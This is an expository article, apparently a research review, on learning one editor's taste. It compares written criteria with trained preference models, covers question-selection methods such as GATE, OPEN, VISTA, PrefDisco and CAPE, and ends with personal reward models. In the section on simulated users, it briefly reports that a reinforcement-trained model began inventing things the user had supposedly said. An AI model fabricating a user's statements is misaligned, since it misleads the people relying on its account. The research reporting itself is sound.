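|---|---|
| Eight criteria | 0.607 |
| 144 criteria | 0.665 |
| Estimated limit for criteria | 0.668 |
| Trained model | 0.79 |
| Trained model, estimated limit after removing spurious cues | about 0.73 |

The score has clearly levelled off as criteria are added. Going from eight criteria to 144 raised it by 0.058, and a longer search would add almost nothing. The score could reach 0.73 only if the search had missed one criterion worth as much as the last 136 together, or several that add up to the same.

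Removing spurious cues cuts the trained model's lead over written criteria by about half, from 0.12 to 0.06. If we count from 0.5, the score for random guessing, written criteria miss about 42% of what the trained model can predict before the cleaning and about 27% after it. Spangher and colleagues report a range of 34% to 43% for this task, which is higher than the 27% implied by the fully cleaned figures.

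The criteria model also depends on the language model that applies the criteria. If that model judges "rhythm" badly, the criterion will look useless however well it is worded. By extrapolating from judges of different sizes, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 on any task. Adding all of that on the story task would bring the criteria to about 0.70 and leave a gap of only about 0.03 below 0.73. Because that gap would be small and each trained model comes from a single training run, it would be hard to conclude much from this task alone. The broader case relies on gaps appearing in nearly all of the 42 tasks.

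Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the gap consists of tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations one at a time, so an explanation they did not think of could still be correct. They also note that no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. A good fiction editor might be able to state a criterion that was not in the large collection of rubrics or the output of the four algorithms.

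The study also excludes personal taste, which is in the same term as noise in the sum, so the 0.73 does not measure how much of her own taste this editor could state.

### Where criteria come close

Criteria cover at least 85% of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. These figures are for whole fields, and the gaps on single tasks reach 26% in mathematics and 28% in programming. Programs alone cover much less, between 13% and 80% depending on the task. In mathematics, checks for correctness barely predict which answer a questioner accepts (AUC of at most 0.55), while criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" reach about 0.65.

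Together, the criteria account for about 85% of what predicts votes on jokes, and those about misdirection and how widely a joke might spread account for much of it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

How people make the decision also matters. Criteria best capture choices by a few experts, such as prizes and best-of lists, and are worst at capturing crowd votes. For stories, the experts' lists show no gap, whereas criteria capture only 57% of the predictable preference in readers' ratings. The gap also tends to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. That is plausible, but forums where thousands vote differ from prize juries in many other ways.

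An editor who chooses openings is more like the jury than the crowd, which is mildly encouraging for written criteria. But expert choices are often the hardest to predict overall, and the gap between the two models can be zero because both predict poorly.

Two annotators examined texts that the trained model had scored highly and the criteria model had not. They mostly noticed clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty of idea or style. A model trained on thousands of stories has some basis for judging novelty, which a judge who reads one story at a time lacks, so part of the gap between the two models may come from missing context. The editor can write "no openings we've all seen before", but an assistant needs the last few years of magazines to apply it.

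### What selecting by criteria loses

A small difference in AUC can matter when an assistant has to pick one item. For tasks where people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to the same question, Spangher and colleagues compared each model's top pick with the actual choice. The trained model matched that choice more often in 13 of 16 tasks, with a lead of 6 percentage points for upvoted stories and 17 for highly cited papers. When the two models picked different stories and one was right, the trained model was right about three times in five.

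The researchers then looked at machine-written text, where criteria often serve as the target. For each prompt, they collected human stories and stories from three language models, with instructions ranging from "write like a human" to a polished literary style. Each scoring model ranked the whole pool. On average, the trained model's top-ranked story was at the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked story was only at the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Choosing by stated criteria therefore lost more on the unstated preference than choosing by the trained model lost on the stated one.

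Over 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model gave higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. If an assistant generates twenty openings and keeps the one that best meets the criteria on the editor's list, it may systematically select against whatever she left off. This resembles the finding that people who analyse their reasons may give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words.

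The evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Nobody asked people which of the generated stories they preferred, so both models could be wrong. The trained model receives the criterion scores as input, so its choices are likely to agree with the criteria, while the criteria model does not use what the trained model learned from the text. That design explains some of the difference between 70 and 60. The researchers only selected among finished stories. Training a writing model on either score might produce a larger or different loss.

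### Learning from journals' decisions

Academic journals provide a large record of what experts select. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether a model could learn from this record which research ideas a field values. They reduced published articles to short pitches that gave the question and the theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The model had to sort each pitch into one of four tiers, defined by the standing of the journal that published the article.

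In management research, the study compared models and people on 120 pitches, 30 from each tier. The people included 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The fine-tuned models had been trained on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement to reason before answering | 40.3% |
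| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were given written criteria for originality and usefulness. The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, is much smaller but was trained on recorded judgments. GPT-5.5, tested later, performed about as well as the frontier average, and more reasoning did not improve its performance.

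The experts' 41.6% is a weak form of majority vote because it covers only the 89 pitches without a tied vote, and each pitch had about three expert ratings. The experts also judged only the idea, whereas the journals had accepted complete papers.

Much of the frontier models' trouble was in using the four-tier scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues showed two pitches at a time and asked which was better, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 78.7%, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84.3%. So the general models could rank the ideas fairly well but mostly lacked the field's cutoffs between tiers. An assistant with no record of the editor's choices may likewise be able to pick the stronger of two openings but not judge whether either is good enough to run.

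The labels allow another shortcut. Every article in a journal has the same tier, and the management articles come from just 19 journals. If one prestigious journal publishes a lot on a certain topic, a model can score well by recognising that topic without judging the idea. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, the models would have done better before fine-tuning. But a model can learn which topics go with which tier only from the labels, so their argument doesn't rule out this shortcut.

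Their test with shortened pitches is more informative. When shortening removed much of the theoretical framing, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently relied heavily on the form of the pitch. The larger one had learned something less dependent on form, but that could be the pitch's topic, which shortening doesn't remove.

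### Taste or popularity

Citations are an even larger record. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained models to reason about both titles and abstracts and predict which paper had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of their best model, based on Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model without this training, scored 81.6%.

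In this task, general capability helped nearly as much as special training. Reasoning also worked, whereas in the journal study a model trained to reason did worse than one trained to give the tier directly. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why, so it would be premature to conclude from the journal result that reasoning makes a model's taste worse. This task asks for a comparison, while the journal study asks for a tier, and the citation record is about 160 times as large as the management record.

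Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. By that definition the model has learned taste, but whether citations measure taste is the point in dispute. A paper can be cited because it is good, because it introduces a dataset that many researchers need, or because its subject is fashionable. In one of their examples, the model explains its choice partly by "citation momentum".

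Famous authors and fashionable fields cannot fully explain the improvement, because training raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points even when both papers were linked to the same academic or dealt with closely similar topics. The model trained on citations also predicted which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher, with 88.5% accuracy, but it was nearly as accurate (86.3%) at predicting which of two papers had attracted more attention online. It could have succeeded on both tests by learning quality that the public also notices, or by learning popular preferences that reviewers share. Testing it on pairs where reviewers and the public disagree would help distinguish these explanations.

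Gong and colleagues object to citations because they build up over years, depend on the journal and the authors' connections, and are unknown to a reviewer who has to decide now. A journal's decision is closer to that judgment, but a journal's prestige is also partly a form of popularity, and journals may prefer safe work to new work, as the researchers acknowledge. Different records from one field can also reward different things. Among the academic papers Spangher and colleagues studied, the criteria that predict citations agreed only moderately with those that predict prizes (rank correlation 0.47).

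The magazine has the same choice of records. Page views show what readers click on, so an assistant trained on them would learn to please readers, perhaps with openings the editor dislikes. Her decisions to run or cut are better evidence of her taste, provided the folder contains what she cut. Those decisions also depend on the space available and what writers happened to send. Marking which openings she cut for quality and which for length would take her little effort and make the record more useful.

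### When to use which

Written criteria work best for rules that the editor already knows but that rarely come up in her past decisions. If the magazine never opens with an anonymous source, she may have rejected only one such opening in ten years, and a sentence stating the rule is far better evidence than that one rejection. Criteria also help when her standard has just changed. If she decided yesterday to stop running scenes at dawn, every older example in the folder reflects the old standard. The journal study shows a slower version of this problem. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 classified 46.7% of recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for one trained on more recent decisions, mainly because the older model rated too many pitches exceptional.

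Recorded judgments are more useful when the editor decides quickly and her reasons are not enough to decide new cases. If her list includes "sounds like us", the assistant still needs examples to know what that means. Recorded judgments also work better when the assistant will select from many drafts, since anything missing from the list then affects every selection.

This advice may not hold when the record is small. The trained models in these studies learned from thousands of judgments or more, while the editor's folder may hold fifty. A short list of accurate criteria could predict her choices better than a model trained on those fifty, even if the model would do better with a few thousand. She therefore cannot use an articulability gap measured on a crowd of readers to decide which source to prefer.

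Using both is often sensible. She can mark the openings before she writes any criteria, because stating reasons may change later choices. A capable model then drafts criteria from the marked openings, and she removes the wrong ones and adds rules that the folder could not show. Her approval is not enough to validate the draft, since people readily explain choices they never made. Before drafting, somebody should therefore set aside part of the folder, and later have the model predict those choices from the criteria, from the remaining examples, and from both together. If adding the examples does not improve on the predictions from the criteria alone, it is better to keep the criteria, because she can read them and edit them when she changes her mind. If the examples do improve the predictions, the assistant should keep using them, even if neither she nor the model can describe what they add.

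## Choosing which questions to ask the person

Past decisions and written criteria will leave some cases open. The editor's folder may show that she usually prefers plain statements to scenes, but not whether she would make an exception for an unusual scene. An assistant can ask her, but it has to find questions that are worth her time and recognise when it has asked enough.

In the standard method, the model assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the person. It works out how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, asks the one that would reduce it most, and uses the answer to update the probabilities. It repeats this until further answers would not change what it does.

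### One round of questioning

Suppose an assistant has three explanations for why the editor chose B, the plain statement, over A, the surveyor at dawn.

| Hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|
| She prefers plain statements to scenes | 0.5 |
| She likes scenes, but not stale ones such as a surveyor at dawn | 0.3 |
| She wants an opening unlike the preceding article's, which was a scene | 0.2 |

The entropy of these probabilities is 1.49 bits. The assistant could show her either of two new pairs, telling her that the preceding article opens with a statistic. Each pair includes a plain statement. In the first pair, the alternative is a fresh scene, and only the first hypothesis predicts that she will choose the statement. In the second, the alternative is another scene of a surveyor at dawn, and only the third hypothesis predicts that she will choose the scene.

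The pair with the fresh scene would provide 1 bit of information on average. If she chooses the statement, only the first hypothesis remains, so the entropy is zero. If she chooses the scene, the other two hypotheses remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average of these two entropies is 0.49 bits, 1 bit less than at the start. The pair with the surveyor would provide only 0.72 bits, because 80% of the time her answer would rule out only the least likely hypothesis.

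This average reduction is the expected information gain of a question *q*:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

Here θ stands for the hypotheses about the person, and the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. The same quantity equals the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew which hypothesis was true. This second form makes it easy to allow for mistakes. If 10% of her answers are wrong, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each answer come from noise. The pair with the fresh scene then yields 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. In the pair with the surveyor, she would now choose the scene 26% of the time, which gives 0.83 − 0.47, or 0.36 bits.

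So the assistant should not simply ask about whatever it finds hardest to predict. If two openings are so alike that the editor would choose between them at random, her answer has a full bit of uncertainty, but all of it is noise, so the assistant would learn nothing about her taste by asking.

Suppose the assistant shows her the fresh scene, and assume a 10% error rate in her choices. If she chooses the statement, the probabilities of the three hypotheses become 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If she chooses the scene, they become 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, and the best next question is one that separates the second hypothesis from the others.

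### When another answer would change nothing

An assistant can be very uncertain about the editor and still have no reason to ask her anything. When it only has to choose between A and B after an article that opens with a scene, all three hypotheses predict B, so it can recommend B with 1.49 bits of uncertainty left.

A harder case is when the assistant must choose between a statement and a fresh scene after an article that opens with a statistic. Once the person has picked the statement in the first pair, the assistant is 90% confident that she would pick it again. Another pair of the same kind would yield 0.21 bits of information on average. But if her answer contradicted the first one, the assistant's confidence would fall only to 50%, which is no reason to switch, so a rule that looks one question ahead would stop asking.

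That may be too early. If the assistant asked her about two more pairs and switched to the scene when both answers contradicted the first, its recommendation would be right 97% of the time instead of 90%, provided that her errors are independent. Whether that improvement justifies two more questions depends on how harmful a bad recommendation would be and how much the questions would disrupt her.

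*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that doesn't require anyone to quantify how bad mistakes are. The system stops when the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the expected gain from the best question at the start. If the editor's assistant used a fraction of one half, it would stop after she chose the statement, because the best expected gain would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. It would continue after she chose the scene, because another question could still yield 0.53 bits.

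VISTA summarises a person's survey answers as 32 numbers, with a margin of uncertainty around each. To choose a question, it draws 64 plausible sets of these numbers and estimates which answer would help most in predicting the person's responses to a set of target questions. It values an answer only for that purpose, not for what it reveals about the person in general. This is sensible for an assistant that only screens openings, since the editor's views on headlines are useful only if they help to predict her views on openings.

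The researchers tested VISTA on recorded answers from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, each of whom had answered about 130 questions. VISTA stopped after 6% of the questions and achieved 94% of the accuracy gain from using all the answers. Standard adaptive testing, which also picks informative questions but stops when its estimate of the person is precise enough, achieved at most 42% of that gain. Because VISTA used existing answers and nobody took the shortened questionnaire, the test could not show how people would respond to its questions in the order it chose.

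### Letting a language model write the questions

A survey's questions are already written, but somebody has to write the questions about the editor's taste in openings. A language model can do this without calculating information gain. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to produce the most informative next question. One version wrote example cases for the person to judge, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open-ended ones. GPT-4 then read the conversation and predicted the person's judgments on new cases.

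The experiment had 388 participants and three tasks. Participants judged whether they would want to read each of 16 online articles, whether it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations, or whether each of 54 strings looked like a valid email address. Before judging, each person spent up to five minutes using one version of GATE or an alternative. One alternative, used in all three tasks, was to write a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, some people instead labelled examples drawn at random from a collection of 160,000 news stories or in turn from 15 clusters of similar stories.

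The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, and gave more credit to methods that raised it quickly. Open-ended questions beat every alternative for the articles and the email addresses, and did about as well as a written paragraph for the bread. The advantage is less consistent across all versions of GATE. In an earlier version of the paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GATE beat written paragraphs in seven of ten settings by the measure that rewards speed, and in six by the final score. The gains levelled off within the five minutes, so a longer conversation of the same kind might not have helped much.

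Participants found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to label cases or say yes or no. Those who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. On a seven-point scale, they rated their coverage of their own taste in articles at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

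Talking to the model did not noticeably change people's preferences. People who used GATE gave about the same proportion of yes answers to each test case as people who wrote paragraphs. This comparison could miss changes that cancel out, such as when a conversation makes one person stricter and another more lenient.

### Calculating which comparison to ask about

GPT-4 may misjudge which question would be most informative, so Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work between GPT-4 and a statistical model. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model then tracks how much weight the person gives each feature. It assumes that an item's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and it converts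 differences between scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Each question compares two options, each with two features. Ten features make 45 such options and 990 possible comparisons, few enough for the system to calculate the expected gain of every one. GPT-4 turns the comparison with the highest expected gain into an ordinary question with two invented examples, and the statistical model uses the answer to update the weights.

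The researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of questioner and predictor. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN did best overall. With the same statistical predictor, its comparisons led to better predictions than those GPT-4 chose alone. People who had to interpret the raw lists of features did much worse, so GPT-4's wording mattered too.

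When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, its own open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison. A free-text answer can contain much more information than the single bit in a choice between two options. The statistical model could not read free text, so OPEN's advantage came largely from making better use of simpler answers. GPT-4's poorer use of those answers may be a weakness specific to that model. A current model that can write and run code could keep track of the weights itself, though Handa and colleagues could not test this in 2024.

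Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, which is some evidence against asking the editor to rank her criteria. A ranking does not show whether the first criterion matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much. Reducing OPEN's own weights to a ranking also made its predictions worse.

### Asking too little

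In these experiments, a time limit determined how long the questioning lasted. Models that can choose when to stop have tended to stop early. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems in fields such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. The models had to solve each problem and explain the answer in a way that suited a simulated user, for example with little jargon or plenty of reassurance. They could ask up to five questions first, but asked about 1.5 on average.

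A score of zero means that the answer suited the user no better than the same model's generic answer, and 100 means that it suited the user as well as the answer that model wrote when given the full list of the user's preferences. Of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, 61 (29%) scored below zero, which means that asking questions made the answers suit users less well on average. The highest score for any combination was 40.

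Asking more questions generally went with better scores, but asking too few does not explain all the failures. When models had to ask a fixed number of questions, raising that number improved results in social reasoning but worsened them in mathematics and science. Models also solved fewer problems correctly when given the user's full list of preferences (62%) than when told nothing about the user (65%). Some of the failures therefore came from using the answers badly. For example, an assistant told that the editor likes plain statements may remove every detail from an opening she would otherwise have published.

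The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. Among those tested, the newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored above zero on all ten problem sets, while the later Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below zero on five. These comparisons are rough because a model whose generic answers already suit most users has little room to improve, and small differences can then produce large positive or negative scores.

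### Learning which tastes go together

A model can learn more from each answer if it knows which preferences tend to occur together. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE on this idea and tested it on four of the PrefDisco problem sets. CAPE first learns how preferences correlate from complete preference profiles. It then asks a new user about one criterion at a time and uses each answer to revise its predictions for all the others. In one example, if the user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE next asks about formal definitions, but if the user welcomes it, CAPE asks about humour.

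Each user in this test cared about two to four criteria from a longer list, and CAPE considered 15 from that list. If three of the 15 matter to a user, five questions chosen at random will cover one of them on average. Each system in the comparison could ask five questions and passed its predictions to GPT-4.1, which wrote the answer. On the scale below, 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with knowledge of all the user's preferences.

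| System | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to ask good questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average user's preferences, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE has about 12,000 parameters and the Llama models have 8 billion. Bose and colleagues conclude that model capacity matters little here and that performance is limited mainly by how well a system uses the structure in people's preferences. But the Llama model in the first row had not seen the profiles, so most of its deficit reflects missing information about the population. The more useful comparison is with the third row, where a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone was average came within four to six points of CAPE.

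Reinforcement learning rewarded the other Llama model only for the final answer, so it had no direct way to learn which questions had helped. It ended up asking nearly everyone the same questions. On the mathematics problems, its next question never depended on the user's reply. When two users gave different replies, CAPE asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases. Even so, choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question compared with asking at random, because both versions used the learned correlations to fill in the rest of the profile.

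These correlations may not hold for real people. Language models generated the profiles in PrefDisco, and the researchers trained and tested CAPE on the same kind of profile. To use this approach for the editor, a developer would need complete records from many real editors. A few hundred such records might help more than a better rule for picking questions.

### Hypotheses that nobody included

The information gain calculation covers only the listed hypotheses. Suppose the editor chooses by rhythm, and none of the assistant's three hypotheses mentions it. Her answers will still raise the probability of whichever hypothesis fits them best, and the assistant's uncertainty will fall even though all three are wrong. OPEN has this weakness because its ten features stay fixed during the conversation. Handa and colleagues suggest that a later version could add features when the existing ones explain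 the answers poorly.

The assistant can detect some of these failures by checking its predictions against her answers. If 10% of her answers are errors, the correct hypothesis should match about nine in ten. It would match six or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a result that poor is a good reason to look for another explanation.

Open-ended questions are one way to find it, since the editor may mention rhythm unprompted. But a questioner can ignore what people volunteer. A participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". In the GATE experiments, a participant told Mixtral, an openly available model, that he loved post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral then asked about little else for more than ten turns. When he changed the subject to running, it asked whether he had read about how running builds resilience in real emergencies.

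Expected information gain also doesn't measure how useful an answer will be. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) give the example of a recruiter who asks a candidate either about willingness to relocate or about coffee and tea. Either answer can supply one bit of information, but only the answer about relocation helps the recruiter. They also argue that an interviewer cannot always specify in advance what would be useful. For example, a candidate may mention having worked at NASA, which opens a line of questions that wasn't on any checklist.

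To test whether models agree on what is worth pursuing, researchers measured how strongly 11 openly available models judged each of 142 short arguments worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their judgments was between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, the largest Llama model gave an argument about multi-party systems a score of 1.00 for the topic of opposing collectivism, while all three Qwen models scored it at about zero.

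De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews in which each model repeatedly chose a view to ask about and a simulated respondent confirmed it or did not. The models did not write any questions. The low agreement shows that the choice of model can change the course of an interview, but not which model would interview best, because there was no correct answer about what to pursue. The problem is smaller for the editor's screening assistant, which has a definite decision to make and can value each question by its effect on that decision. It matters more in her first conversation with the assistant, when it is not yet clear which features of an opening are important.

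### Answers that mislead

Even a good question can get a bad answer, or one that the model misreads. In the GATE email task, GPT-4 asked a participant whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign. He said no, and later accepted an address with a period there. When GPT-4o read the same conversation, it predicted that he would reject the address. Li, Tamkin and colleagues attribute this error to GPT-4o's sensitivity to noisy answers. But his two responses are compatible if he meant that a period is optional. Asking him about an address without a period would have settled what he meant.

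People may also produce an answer because the question seems to require one. If the assistant asks the editor for three things she dislikes about A, she will probably name three, even if she rejected it for one reason or for none she can identify. The experiments on choice blindness suggest that invented reasons may sound the same as real ones.

Repeating a question can make the assistant overconfident. Suppose it asks a person in three different wordings whether she prefers plain statements, and she says yes each time. If it treats the answers as independent and each as 90% reliable, its confidence will rise from 50% to 99.9%. But if she is repeating one theory about her own taste, the second and third answers add nothing, and its confidence should stay at 90%. It would be better to use the second question to ask her to choose between actual openings, because her choice can contradict the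 theory.

Fatigue reduces the value of later answers. Xu, Adams and colleagues cite survey research that found respondents answer with less care as a questionnaire goes on. If the editor's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the value of an evenly split question falls from 0.53 to 0.28 bits. An assistant that assumes a constant error rate will overestimate what it can learn from a tired person and ask too many questions. GATE and OPEN provide little evidence about fatigue because their conversations lasted only five minutes.

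### Simulated users who can state everything

Researchers can test thousands of conversations cheaply with simulated users, which don't tire. In PrefDisco, the simulated user has a written list of preferences and answers each question truthfully from the list without volunteering anything else. This makes the task harder in one way, since real people often say more than a question requires, but far too easy in another, because the simulated user can put every preference into words.

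This can reverse the ranking of two questions. The assistant could ask the editor whether she generally prefers plain statements to scenes, which would separate the first hypothesis from the others, or show her the pair with the surveyor at dawn, which would separate the third. Suppose a simulated user answers both questions without error, while the editor is wrong about her general preferences 30% of the time and chooses the wrong opening from a pair 10% of the time.

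| | Direct question | Pair of openings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| The editor | 0.12 bits | 0.36 bits |

A developer who tested both questions on simulated users would choose the direct one, although the assistant would learn three times as much about the editor from the pair. The 30% error rate for the direct question is invented, but the pair would be more informative at any rate above about 16%.

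Li, Tamkin and colleagues repeated the GATE experiments with GPT-4 playing invented users, which allows a limited check of simulated users against real people. The methods that did better with simulated users generally also did better with people on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on the one about the ethics of stealing bread. The researchers suggest that a one-line persona, such as a follower of Kant, may not capture the subtleties of human moral judgment. Such personas seem likely to miss the subtleties of taste in prose too.

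A simulated user can also be too helpful. Bose and colleagues tried one that elaborated on its answers instead of giving the minimum. The model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them. The researchers used the less talkative version for their main results.

Some of these faults are avoidable. Xu, Adams and colleagues also tested VISTA on simulated diners who can only choose between two meals and who choose inconsistently. Even given a diner's exact taste, a method could predict only 66% of those choices. With a simulated editor that answers in the same way, a questioner at least could not succeed by simply asking for the editor's standard. But the editor's taste would still consist of features a researcher had thought of, so the test could not show whether a questioner would discover one that nobody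 had listed.

### What a better questioner can obtain

None of these studies had a frontier model from 2026 question real people, so the effect of recent progress is largely unknown. The older evidence is mixed. Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4 overall in the GATE comparison, even though it tended to stay on a single topic, and newer models in PrefDisco sometimes did worse than older ones. OPEN improved on GPT-4's choice of comparisons by adding a calculation, without using a more capable language model.

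A more capable model could still help in ways these tests barely measure. It could suggest that rhythm matters before the editor mentions it, or notice that her last three answers fit none of its explanations. It could also replace a question she can't answer with one she can. She may have no idea how much rhythm matters to her, but the model can write two openings that present the same facts in the same order, vary only the rhythm, and ask which she prefers. This takes a lot of skill, because a careless rewrite will also change the length or emphasis, and it will then be unclear which difference led to her choice.

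If a person chooses at random between two openings that differ in rhythm, the question has no expected gain, however well the model wrote it. She may not care about rhythm, or she may care about a kind of rhythm that the pair did not vary, which a capable model can test with another pair. But the model can't recover a preference she has not formed. If she has never edited a certain type of opening, her first few answers about it may depend mostly on which examples the model shows her. The model could learn more by waiting until she has edited a few openings of that type before asking again.

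## Fitting a model to one person's choices and edits

Suppose the assistant has fifty of the editor's choices, some from her folder and some from her answers to its questions. It needs a model that can use them to score new openings. The usual tool is an ordinary reward model, which gives each text the same score regardless of the reader or occasion.

### What a single ranking loses

Suppose 60% of the magazine's articles come after an article that opens with a statistic, and the rest come after one that opens with a scene. The editor prefers A, the surveyor at dawn, after a statistic and B, the plain statement, after a scene. A model given only A and B, without the preceding article, has to rank the same one first every time. Ranking A first is better, but it is still wrong in 40% of cases, and fitting the model to more of her choices would not reduce that error.

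A single score also works poorly when people disagree. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a group of annotators in which 60% like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Training on their pooled choices favours directness, so the model does not suit the 40%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is absent from the model's input, such as who is choosing, what day it is, or which criterion they have in mind. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way, with the Bradley-Terry formula and plenty of evenly sampled comparisons, ranks options by Borda count, an old voting rule that here scores each option by its average probability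 of winning against the others.

The rule can give a surprising result if we add an opening C, which begins with a quotation. After a statistic, the editor ranks the openings A, B, C. After a scene, she wants anything but another scene, so she ranks them B, C, A.

| Opening | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scene) | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (statement) | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
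| C (quotation) | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A beats each of the others in most cases, but the reward model will rank B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count. The ranking of A and B also depends on C, since A would have come first if nobody had shown her an opening with a quotation.

Borda count may still be a reasonable rule here. A is her last choice in 40% of cases and B never is, and running a scene after a scene might spoil the page. But her choices don't record how much worse she thinks that would be. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons cannot in general reveal which option is best on average. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university applications. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer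 students, so the model learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

A model can still rank options correctly when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to all of them. But the preceding article makes scenes better and statements worse, or the reverse, so the model can misorder them without it. Including the article in the model's input fixes this.

The problem is harder when nobody knows what information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on chatbot replies that some people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version explained 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores and 77% in harmlessness scores, but only 53% when the two sets were mixed without labels. If the editor's assistant found an unusually wide range of scores for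 scenes, that would show that something unrecorded affects how she judges them, though the assistant would still have to find out what it is.

### Shared features and personal weights

When the missing context is who is choosing, a name or number in the record is enough to restore it. A personal reward model then splits the score into two parts:

r(x) = w · f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The features *f* describe the text and are the same for everybody. The weights *w* are specific to one person, and a weight is negative if that person dislikes the feature. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn the features from many people's choices. For a new person, they keep the features fixed and estimate only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression.

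A few pairs can be enough to fit a model to one person because the model has already learned from other people's data which differences between texts matter. Learning those differences from scratch takes thousands of comparisons. Learning how much one person cares about six known differences takes far fewer, and in the researchers' tests, using more than six helped little. A separate model for each simulated user needed about 25 times as many answers to do as well.

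Here is one update for the editor. Suppose other editors' choices have supplied two features, plainness and freshness. B is plain but not fresh, so it scores 1 and 0. A, a stale scene, scores 0 and 0, and a fresh scene scores 0 and 1. The average editor puts a weight of 0.85 on both features. The assistant starts with these weights, and then sees the editor choose B over a fresh scene. The difference between the two openings is *d* = (1, −1), and the new weights are those that maximise

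log σ(w · d) − |w − w̄|² / 2τ²

The first term, where σ is the logistic function, is larger when the weights explain her choice. The second term penalizes moving away from the average weights w̄. This penalty is smaller when τ², which measures how much editors vary, is large. If τ² is 2, her weight on plainness rises from 0.85 to 1.37 and her weight on freshness falls from 0.85 to 0.33.

| Forecast | Before | After |
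|---|---|---|
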